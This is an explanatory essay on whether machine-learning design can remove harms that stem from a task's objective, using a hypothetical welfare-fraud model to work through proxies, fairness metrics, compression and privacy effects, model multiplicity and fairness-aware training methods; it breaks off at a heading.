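# Whether machine learning design can remove ethical problems that come from the task objective

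## What is a task objective, and what is left to design?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past examples instead of having a programmer write them. Banks use it to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use it to pick patients for extra care, and social media companies use it to choose what each person sees. Some of these systems have harmed people, for instance by making more mistakes about one group than about another, and computer scientists have developed many methods for finding and correcting such faults. Most of these methods change which data engineers use, how they train the model, or where they set the cut-off for a decision, but not what the system is for. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) argues that ethical considerations apply to the task as well as to individual models and datasets. If so, some harms may remain however well the system is engineered.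 To identify them, we need to distinguish the task from the engineering.

### From an aim to a running system

An imaginary welfare office receives 1,000 applications a month and has too few investigators to check them all. (Amsterdam has tried a model for this kind of work.) The managers want to catch applications that would lead to wrong payments. This is the aim, which is what the people who commission a system want from it, stated in ordinary words.

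An aim is too vague for a computer to work with, so engineers need a target, which is a measurable quantity that they can train a model to predict. The office has files on applications that its investigators checked in past years, and each file records whether the investigator found an error above some amount. The target can therefore be "an investigator would record an error". This is a proxy, a stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. It misses errors that investigators overlooked, and it treats a forged payslip the same as a misread question on the form. The aim and the target together make up the task objective. Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for turning an aim into a target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed loan payment.

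The next element is a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible mistake. Training searches for the model with the lowest average penalty on the old files. Here x is what the form contains (income, rent, household size), and Y is the target, which is 1 if an investigator would record an error and 0 otherwise. Training usually produces a score r(x) that approximates the probability that Y = 1 for an applicant with those answers.

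To turn scores into decisions, the office must pick a threshold and flag everyone above it. If a needless check and a missed error are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show in their textbook chapter *Classification*. If one is worse than the other, flagging is the better choice when r(x) exceeds a/(a + b), where a is how bad a needless check is and b is how bad a missed error is. An office that regards a missed error as four times as bad as a needless check will therefore flag anyone whose score is above 0.2. People at the office then act on the flag, and may ask for three months of bank statements or hold back the payment until the check is over.

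Data, features, model type, training method and threshold are implementation choices, because the office can change any of them without changing the aim or target.

### How a target comes about

In theory, managers state an aim and engineers translate it into a technical problem. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this process at one company. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

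Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually defined a good lead as one that the dealer can finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve the loan. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists declared the matching impossible. The team turned to credit scores. It had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which differed between suppliers. The business analysts then cited the market wisdom that approval becomes much more likely above a score of 500. With a single cut-off, most of the differences between ranges stopped mattering, and the target became "credit score above 500". The team had replaced quality with financeability, financeability with dealers' decisions,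 and those decisions with a credit score, which Passi and Barocas call "a *chain* of proxies".

The models also did not work. They did little better than chance for the many people who fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line. Free tax data by postcode did not help, and the company decided against buying better data that it could not try first. Two months later, it halted the project.

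The two versions would have treated people differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off, a person with a score of 480 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed such people before. But matching would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the cut-off might have pushed dealers to consider people they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not say which is better, and the answer depends on which problem one minds more. They report that the team never debated the question, and that missing data and the price of more data decided it.

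That study covers one firm, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in its other projects. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found much the same habit of making do with the data at hand. Their interviewees wanted a target to be valid (to capture what it was meant to capture), but also predictable, simple, cheap and easy to reuse in other places. They tolerated flaws in validity but held firm on accuracy, and one used a fixed accuracy threshold to decide whether a project should go ahead. Another set out to predict heart complications in diabetics, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney complications, which tracked the blood markers already in the data. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that data scientists tend to move towards targets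 a model can predict well.

### The value judgements in an optimisation problem

Once engineers have a target, they can state the rest as an optimisation problem, in which they look for the permitted option that does best on a stated goal. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) analyses such problems and finds value judgements at every stage.

If the welfare office asks which applications to check, it has already assumed that checking applicants is the way to prevent wrong payments. Rewriting a confusing form is not among the options, so no solver can select it. The office must also choose what the objective counts. If it counts only overpayments, it leaves out the family that receives too little, and if it counts both, it must decide how much weight to give each. Laufer and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the formula alone whether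 an omission was careless or deliberate. A shirt maker that minimises the cost of cloth may end up with a factory where conditions are dangerous, and the formula is the same whether or not the managers knew.

A value can also enter as a constraint, a condition that every permitted option must meet. A constraint rules options out but does not affect the choice among those left, so the best solution tends to only just meet it. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats builds the minimum. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to run its transport. Private firms might maximise profit under a contract that guarantees some service to poor districts, or a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both schemes include the same two values, access and thrift, but they could produce very different levels of service.

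People make further judgements in measurement, in computing (engineers sometimes choose a loss because it is easy to calculate) and in use. For example, an office that optimises each month separately ignores that this month's checks become next year's training data. For Laufer and colleagues, calling a decision "optimal" therefore does not justify it by itself. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the opposite decision optimal, and any decision is optimal given a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options.

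### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that the office runs its model on 1,000 applications from one month, and that someone could find out what an investigator would have recorded for each.

| | Investigator would record an error | Investigator would record none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
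| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of people who actually have the predicted trait, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait who are flagged, 180 of 900, or 20%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who lack the trait. These are the same 180 people, but out of the 240 flagged, so the rate is 75%. An applicant whose papers are in order has a 20% chance of a needless check, while an investigator who opens a flagged file has a 75% chance of finding nothing. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait who are missed, 40 of 100, or 40%.

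Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, is 78% here. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but useless, so most of the debate about fairness concerns the other measures.

### A test with a perfect model

Harms that come from the task objective would remain even if a model predicted its target perfectly, while harms that come from the implementation would disappear.

In the welfare office, a perfect model would flag 100 files instead of 240. It would eliminate the 180 needless checks, and therefore any difference between groups in how often such checks occur. But the 100 would still include the applicant who misread a question about rent, because the target does not separate mistakes from fraud. And if investigators have always searched harder in one district, the model would flag exactly the files they would have marked.

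Schnoebelen (2017), in *Goal-Oriented Design for Ethical Machine Learning and NLP*, made an early argument along these lines about a study that claimed to infer criminality from faces. Schnoebelen writes that however many times engineers improve such a model, meeting its goal will create a group of "criminal-looking people" who reject the label. But the argument does not consider a perfect model. Even the working detector that Schnoebelen imagines produces some false positives, and the worst harms fall on those innocent people. A perfect model would spare them, so an objection to the purpose itself needs other grounds.

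*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers write down what they would ask an oracle who could answer anything about the future, then compare that question with the outcomes in their data. For a child protection hotline, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The data show only whether the hotline received a second call about the child or the child was removed from home. People may call when a child has not been harmed, or fail to call when one has, and calls are more likely for poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. Healthcare costs have a similar flaw as a stand-in for illness. The test can therefore be extended by replacing the perfect predictor of the target with an oracle for the aim. If the ethical problem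 disappears only with the oracle, the target was at fault and a better one would help, but if the problem remains, it lies in the aim.

For one kind of harm, a gap between two groups' average scores, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) supplies a formula. Let D(v) be the difference between the groups' averages of any quantity v. Let f be the thing of real interest, g the recorded outcome that stands in for it, h the score that designers would ideally compute from the limited information they keep on each person, and t the score that training on a finite sample actually yields. (The original writes the last two as functions of that limited information.) Then:

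D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The equation is true by cancellation, but it is useful because it splits the gap in scores into four parts: the real difference between the groups, the effect of the chosen outcome, the effect of the chosen inputs and the effect of training. If scores in two districts differ by 9 points, while true rates of wrong payment differ by 2, recorded errors by 5 and the ideal score by 6, then 9 = 2 + 3 + 1 + 3. A perfect model removes the last two parts and leaves a gap of 5. The parts can also be negative. A badly built model may happen to offset a bias in its target, and perfecting it then widens the gap.

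Many fairness measures cannot detect ethical problems that come from the objective itself, because a model that predicts its target perfectly satisfies them. For a yes-or-no target, predictive parity requires the false discovery rate to be the same in every group, and a perfect model's rate is zero in all of them. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue more generally that if an employer can predict productivity perfectly and maximises profit, its hiring is fair by definition. They propose asking instead who gets to choose the objective.

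### Where the test is unclear

Choosing a target is a design choice. At CarCorp, the same people picked the data and the target, and they picked the target because of the data. So engineers have some power over a harm that comes from the objective, but they cannot cure it without changing the target.

Sometimes there is nothing definite to predict. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which a system could in principle learn, from indeterminacy, where the people concerned have not agreed on a norm. If the office has never decided whether an honest slip counts as a wrong payment, there is no correct answer for an oracle for its aim to give. Dobbe and colleagues hold that mathematics alone cannot settle such cases and that people have to deliberate.

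A perfect implementation may also be impossible. Even the best possible predictor for a given set of data errs when two people give identical answers but have different outcomes. A CarCorp analyst complained that there are a thousand reasons for bad credit and that the company's data captured few of them. A harm can therefore count as an implementation problem under the test even if no real implementation can remove it.

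Predictions also lead to actions, and actions change outcomes. A hospital might withdraw a treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly. If the treatment was helping, they now do badly, and the prediction looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen even with one treatment and two kinds of patient. The model still separates good outcomes from bad after deployment, but using it harms one of the groups. For such systems, a "perfect" model has to be one that correctly predicts what would happen under a stated course of action. Coston and colleagues point to a related gap in the records, since a lender sees defaults only among the people it lent to. Likewise, a welfare office has results only for the files it opened, and a model could match all of those results and still be badly wrong about the unopened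 files.

The test also does little to identify harm that comes from how a model is used. Withholding rent money during a check hurts a correctly flagged family as much as a wrongly flagged one, so even a perfect model would not prevent this harm. But the office could stop withholding the money without changing its aim or its target.

### Removing, reducing and relocating a harm

A fix removes a harm if the harm disappears and no other harm grows in its place. Suppose 30 of the 180 needless checks happen because the software reads an empty rent field as zero. Repairing that fault removes those 30 checks. A fix reduces a harm if less of it remains and nothing else gets worse. For example, fuller income data might cut the other 150 needless checks to 100 without the office missing more errors.

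Relocation means reducing a harm on one measure, for one group or at one time while increasing it elsewhere. The office could raise its threshold and flag 100 people instead of 240. Needless checks might fall from 180 to 60 while missed errors rise from 40 to 60, which shifts part of the harm from applicants to the public budget. It could retrain the model so that some needless checks move from one district to the other, with the total still at 180. Or it could stop checking a district with few recorded errors, which would spare people there this year but leave next year's model with no recent files on them to learn from. Some of these trades may be worth making. Many people would accept 20 more missed errors to spare 120 people a needless check, but an office that tracks only needless checks will record the gain and not the extra missed errors.

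## How much bias can implementation choices add or remove?

Engineers can considerably widen or narrow the gaps between groups by changing only the implementation and keeping the same target. Researchers have long argued over whether these gaps come from the data alone or also from the design of the model. The argument became public in 2020, after a program that sharpens blurred portraits turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed training pictures that mostly showed white people, and critics replied that this excused the designers too easily. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper about such disputes, separates the question of where a bias arises from the question of who is responsible for it. It concludes that bias can arise when people gather data, design an algorithm or build a model.

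### Why a model does more than copy its data

Engineers already accept that the choice of network, loss function and training settings affects accuracy. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that the same choices should also affect who bears the errors. Because training minimises the average penalty, a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the result. A model can get every case in that group wrong and still be 99% accurate. If engineers add another goal, such as a smaller model, the model tends to lose performance on rare cases rather than common ones. The length of training also matters, because networks learn rare and difficult examples late.

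Hooker argues for changing the model partly on practical grounds. To repair a dataset, engineers must know in advance which groups the model will disadvantage, and they need reliable labels for who belongs to them. Large image or text collections seldom have such labels, and a model can often infer a deleted label from other features. Changing the model may take less work. Hooker's two main examples of design choices that affect bias are compression and privacy protection. Later work gives more support to the claim that such choices affect bias than to the idea that rare groups always lose most.

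### Compression

Engineers can make a network cheaper to operate, or small enough to run on a phone, by pruning it, which means deleting many of its weights (the numbers it learned in training). In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, relative to the unpruned network.

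Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. In absolute terms, the men's rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and the women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%. The men's false positives were also men who were not blond, a common group in the data. Blond men were the rare group. The full network already missed 63% of them, and the pruned one missed about 68%. The share of blond women missed rose more, from 19% to about 27%. The experiment therefore shows that compression can change how errors are distributed between groups while barely changing accuracy, but on this measure the rarer group did not have the larger increase in errors.

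The compression method matters too. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* also tested quantization, which left accuracy at 94.65% and changed the usual answer for about 400 pictures, compared with 5,057 when the researchers pruned 95% of the weights. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that engineers can remove up to 90% of a network's weights without adding bias if they prune across the whole network and then train it further.

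The pattern is even less regular for language models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models and found that heavier compression made the models lose a larger share of their knowledge of well-known things than of obscure ones. This is the reverse of what we would expect if compression harmed rare cases first. Average scores for stereotyped answers sometimes hardly changed because one group's score rose while another's fell.

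### Privacy noise

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's record can influence the finished model, so that outsiders cannot work out from the model what the record contained. The usual method changes each step of training. The program computes a separate correction to the model for each example in a small batch, shrinks any correction above a fixed size, adds random noise to the total, and updates the model.

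The program shrinks the largest corrections most and leaves small ones unchanged. Once a model has learned a common group well, that group's examples produce only small corrections, while a rare group's examples still produce large ones. Each batch also has too few rare-group examples to outweigh the noise.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used handwritten digits to test the two steps of differentially private training, shrinking large gradients and adding noise, separately and together. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, which left two or three in each batch of 256. Without either step, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Either step alone lowered the figure for 8s to 93%. Both together lowered it to 77%, but lowered the figure for 2s only to 98%. In a gender classification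 test with 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, differentially private training also reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical account for a simple kind of network. They prove an upper limit on each group's expected loss, in which the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (Λ × γ × F)

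where γ is the group's share of the training data, F is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise, and Λ falls as the shrinking becomes more severe. Halving a group's share, with the rest unchanged, doubles this part of the limit. But a small group with strong features can do better than a larger group with weak ones, so size alone does not settle who loses.

This may help explain some contrary results. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that, on two standard datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy even though the ordinary model was less accurate for women.

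These losses come from the implementation, since an engineer can undo all of them by leaving out the compression or the noise. But when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used larger batches to narrow the accuracy gap for a few people, they weakened the privacy guarantee for everyone in the data.

### Face analysis since 2018

The best-known reduction in a group disparity came in commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to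 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. The task was the same, and overall accuracy had risen.

Better data was part of the remedy. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that IBM built a dataset from Bollywood films, while Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. If Google did this, improving accuracy for dark-skinned people imposed a new burden on some of the poorest among them.

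The gaps have lasted longer in a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study in 2019 using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Many programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to wrongly match two Asian or two African American faces as two white ones. Some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the gap was not inherent in the task. Wrong matches can lead to wrongful arrests, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026.

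NIST still tests face recognition programs for differences between demographic groups. *FRTE Demographics* explains that the testers set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then compare the rate across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. They find that the rate of wrong matches varies between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and name too few training images of a group as one possible cause. Failures to recognise the same person depend more on the picture. They increase when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short traveller, so an airport can reduce some of the gap with better lighting.

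In 2022, the company Idemia said that its facial verification program had nearly identical rates of wrong matches across groups, and Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported that it was also among the most accurate overall. The rest of the industry has not caught up, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps remained in NIST's September 2026 results. In the related task of estimating a person's age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average error and group gaps are falling among the newest programs.

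### Searching through designs

Companies that respond to an audit usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the network's structure contributed. Dooley and colleagues examined that separately in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023). They trained a wide range of existing networks to identify faces and compared their errors on men and women. They then ran an automatic search over network structures and training settings, scoring each candidate on its error and on the difference in error between men and women. On two widely used face datasets, the search produced networks that beat other high-performing designs on both scores and also outperformed existing methods for reducing bias.

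Such a search can stop at the Pareto set, which *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes as the models that can't improve on one score without getting worse on the other. Dooley and colleagues showed that commonly used designs had not reached it. Weerts and colleagues warn, however, that automatic searches mostly cover the modelling stage, while people make many of the choices that affect fairness before and after it.

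Sometimes the amount of bias depends on which product is bought. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which Rickman took 617 real long-term-care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model described the same problems in more emotional terms when the patient appeared to be a woman, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show this gap.

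Developers rarely compare all their options. Simson likens the process to a garden of forking paths, in which people make many small decisions without noticing that they had alternatives. Ten decisions with two options each already allow 1,024 versions of a system. In 2024, Simson and colleagues tested this on one task, predicting which people in vulnerable groups have public health coverage. They ran every combination in a grid of defensible decisions and computed fairness and performance for each. Decisions about evaluation, such as how to sort people into groups, could produce very different fairness scores for the same model. A company could therefore report a better score without changing how it treats anyone, and fairness scores from different studies are hard to compare unless the researchers evaluated their models in the same way.

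### Equally accurate models

These searches are possible because many different models can do a task equally well, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) examine in *Model Multiplicity*. Models with the same overall accuracy may disagree about individuals, sometimes for reasons as trivial as the random numbers used to start training.

Suppose that half of the welfare office's 1,000 applications come from a northern district and half from a southern one, with 50 recorded errors in each. Two models each miss 20 errors per district and cause 180 needless checks in total, so both are 78% accurate. The first causes 120 of those checks in the north and 60 in the south, for false positive rates of 27% and 13%. The second causes 90 in each district, for a rate of 20% in both. The office loses nothing by choosing the second, but the choice only relocates 30 needless checks from north to south. Many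 people would still consider the new division fairer.

American discrimination law gives such comparisons some weight. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm, unless the practice meets a legitimate need and no alternative would meet that need equally well with less discriminatory effect. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that such an alternative almost always exists because of multiplicity, and that the developer is best placed to find it. They therefore propose that the law require developers to look for one.

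Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) examine these difficulties in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* One is that a model can look fairer on the data used to choose it without being fairer on new cases. Suppose the office tests each of 100 models on 200 error-free northern files, and every model has a true false positive rate of 20%. If the models' mistakes are independent, the lowest measured rate will be around 13%. The office would need fresh files to discover that choosing that model had gained nothing. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas also show that finding the best alternative can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, though they regard this as a weak limit on what firms can do. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work and that courts would have to ask whether a search was reasonable.

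It may also be unclear which of two models is less discriminatory. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure can reliably assess bias in face recognition systems. NIST publishes two ratios that can rank the same programs differently. Suppose that one program makes 1, 4, 4 and 4 wrong matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups, and another makes 2, 2, 2 and 6. Dividing the worst rate by the best gives 4 for the first program and 3 for the second, so the second looks fairer. Dividing the worst rate by the average gives about 1.2 and 2, so the first looks fairer.

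### Where the free improvements end

When two models disagree about a case on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 22% of cases can therefore disagree on up to 44% of them, while two that are each wrong on 1% can disagree on at most 2%. Multiplicity leaves a lot of room to choose between models when error rates are high, but it shrinks as models improve, and perfectly accurate models all give the same answers.

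Whether this is good news depends on the gap. A perfect model has no gap in mistakes, so better engineering helps with that kind. If the complaint is that the model flags more people in one group, better engineering may not help, and Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show that group sizes and base rates restrict what is possible. The simplest case takes a few lines to derive. Let p₁ and p₂ be the base rates in two districts of equal size, s₁ and s₂ the shares of people flagged, and e the overall error rate. A district where the model flags 8% of people when 5% have the trait must contain mistakes about at least 3% of its people. In general, each district's error rate is at least the distance between s and p, and it follows that

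|s₁ − s₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − 2e

If investigators would record errors in 5% of southern files and 15% of northern ones, a model with an error rate of 22% could flag the same share of files in both districts. At an error rate of 2%, the shares must differ by at least 6 percentage points, and at an error rate of zero they differ by exactly 10.

There is no general figure for how much bias better implementation can remove without reducing accuracy. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 19 percentage points and Face++ by 30 because their earlier programs were far from the best available. A company that already has one of the best possible models for its data can expect much less. Once every model with a smaller gap between groups also makes more mistakes about the target, the company must accept some loss of accuracy to reduce the gap further. Methods that add a fairness criterion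 to training allow it to make that trade. This limit also depends on the recorded target. If the northern district has more recorded errors only because investigators search harder there, a fairer model will score as less accurate even when it is closer to the truth.

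## How does fairness-aware training work, and what does it achieve?

Fairness-aware training makes a chosen measure more equal across groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. Engineers must choose the measure. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of every group. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, which is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags. Equal opportunity is weaker and covers only people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. In the imaginary welfare office, those are the applicants whose papers are in order, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Some of these measures conflict, so an office usually can't satisfy all of them.

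Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in another. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect model when base rates differ between groups. Equalized odds always permits a perfect model, but it therefore assumes the recorded target is correct.

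Engineers can apply such a measure before, during or after training.

### Before training: reweighting the data

Kamiran and Calders published a method in 2012 that gives each training file a weight. For a file from group a with recorded outcome y, the weight is

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is.

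Suppose the office has 500 old files from each of two districts, with errors in 75 of the northern files and 25 of the southern ones. Each northern file with an error then counts as two thirds of a file, and each southern file with an error counts as two files. Error-free files count as about 1.06 in the north and 0.95 in the south. After weighting, each district has the equivalent of 50 files with errors and 450 without.

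Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare model. The method is easy to add to most training programs, but it doesn't guarantee equal decisions, because two districts can have the same average score while one has more people just above the threshold. Reweighting also trains the model as if the districts had equal error rates. This corrects the data if investigators simply searched harder in the north, but distorts it if northern applications really contain more errors.

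### During training: adding a constraint

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put the fairness measure into the training problem itself. For demographic parity, the problem is to find the model h that solves

minimise error(h), subject to |P(flag | A = a) − P(flag)| ≤ ε for every group a

where ε is the largest gap that the engineers will accept. Ordinary training programs add up penalties file by file, so they can't directly handle a condition about whole groups. Agarwal and colleagues therefore break the problem into a series of ordinary ones. The program trains a model and checks how often it flags each group. If it flags northern applicants too often, the program adds a surcharge for flagging a northern file and a discount for flagging a southern one, then trains again. It repeats this until further changes would gain almost nothing.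 The final system is a mixture of the models from all rounds, and it picks one at random for each new case.

The surcharge for group a is

δ(a) = λ(a)/p(a) − (sum of λ over all groups)

where p(a) is the group's share of the files. The program raises λ(a) when the group is flagged too often and lowers it when the group is flagged too rarely. With two districts of equal size and λ at 0.1 for the north and −0.1 for the south, the surcharges are 0.2 and −0.2. The office counts a needless check as 1 and a missed error as 4, so flagging a file with error probability r is now worthwhile when (1 − r) + δ is less than 4r, or when r exceeds (1 + δ)/5. The threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.24 in the north and 0.16 in the south.

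If the district is one of the model's inputs, this constraint amounts to a separate threshold for each district. If it isn't, the constraint raises the threshold based on answers that correlate with district, such as rent, so a southern applicant whose form resembles a northern one also faces the higher threshold. The advantage is that the office then needs to know people's groups only when it trains the model, not when it makes decisions.

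Agarwal and colleagues prove that the constraint also holds approximately for new cases. The guarantee is weakest for small minorities, because the margin of error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of files from the group, so a group with a hundredth as many files has a margin ten times as wide.

They tested the method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, law exams and occupations. Almost every method they tried greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch occupation data. Reweighting often left substantial gaps. Adjusting thresholds after training removed the gaps almost entirely but sometimes produced more errors than the new method.

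### After training: separate thresholds

Hardt and colleagues change only the thresholds, not the trained model. Suppose the welfare office's model gives one month's applications the following scores, and the scores are accurate, so half of the files with a score of 50% contain an error that an investigator would record.

| Score | Northern files (with errors) | Southern files (with errors) |
|---|---|---|
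| 50% | 102 (51) | 20 (10) |
| 25% | 68 (17) | 12 (3) |
| 5% | 0 (0) | 40 (2) |
| About 2% | 330 (7) | 428 (10) |
| Total | 500 (75) | 500 (25) |

With a single threshold of 20%, the office flags everyone in the top two rows. It therefore checks 102 of the north's 425 error-free applicants, a false positive rate of 24%, and 19 of the south's 475, or 4%.

To equalise these rates, the office chooses the common rate with the lowest total penalty, which here is 12%. It now flags only the top row in the north but the top three rows in the south.

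| | Needless checks, north | Needless checks, south | Missed errors, north | Missed errors, south | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 102 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 197 |
| Equal false positive rates | 51 | 57 | 24 | 10 | 244 |

The office now makes half as many needless checks in the north. But it checks 38 more error-free applicants in the south to find two more errors there, and it misses 17 more errors in the north. This shifts harm from northern applicants to southern ones and to the public budget.

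Equalized odds is harder to achieve. The office now catches 68% of errors in the north and 60% in the south, and no pair of fixed thresholds makes both kinds of rate equal unless the office flags every file or none. Hardt and colleagues solve this by flagging some files at random. In this example, the most efficient solution is to flag a random six in seven of the northern files that score 50% and about four in five of the southern files that score 5%. The office then catches 58% of errors in both districts, but it deliberately ignores some northern files with a 50% chance of containing an error.

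Under equalized odds, the group for which the scores work worst generally limits how accurate decisions can be for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because poor predictions then hurt the organisation making the decisions, which gives it a reason to collect better data. That incentive works only if better data exist and the organisation can afford them. CarCorp, for example, kept a crude target because it would not pay for data it couldn't test.

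### Do more elaborate methods work better?

Hardt and colleagues also prove that their simple method is nearly optimal when the model's scores are good. Its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible equalized-odds rule by at most 2√2 × d, where d is the distance between the model's scores and the best possible scores, measured for the group and outcome where that distance is largest. If d is zero, no other equalized-odds rule can do better. Still, many researchers assumed that a more sophisticated method would do better, and hundreds of papers claimed improvements.

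Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked these claims by training 11,000 models on 11 tasks. The main tasks used American census surveys of 0.6 to 2.3 million records to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' method, and tried 50 random settings for each combination.

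Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were flawed in two ways. Researchers compared methods that allowed small gaps with threshold adjustment that allowed none, and they started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt corrected the first flaw by writing a version of threshold adjustment that permits a gap of any chosen size r. They corrected the second by inventing "unprocessing", which chooses new thresholds for each group to make a fairness-constrained model as accurate as possible with no fairness condition. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

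On every task, they took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within statistical error. Sometimes the best starting model had itself come from a fairness method, but it did better because its scores were more accurate. Fairness methods could also take far more computing time. For example, the method by Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

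For an organisation that wants equal error rates and knows people's groups, the practical advice is to build the most accurate model it can and then set a threshold for each group. Fairness-aware training is still useful when the organisation doesn't know people's groups at the moment of decision, or isn't allowed to use them. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, so results may differ for images and text. Theorists have also constructed cases in which threshold adjustment performs badly.

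If changing thresholds can reproduce the best results of fairness-aware training, the fairness constraint affects how the errors left by the scores are distributed, but adds no new information about applicants.

### Levelling down

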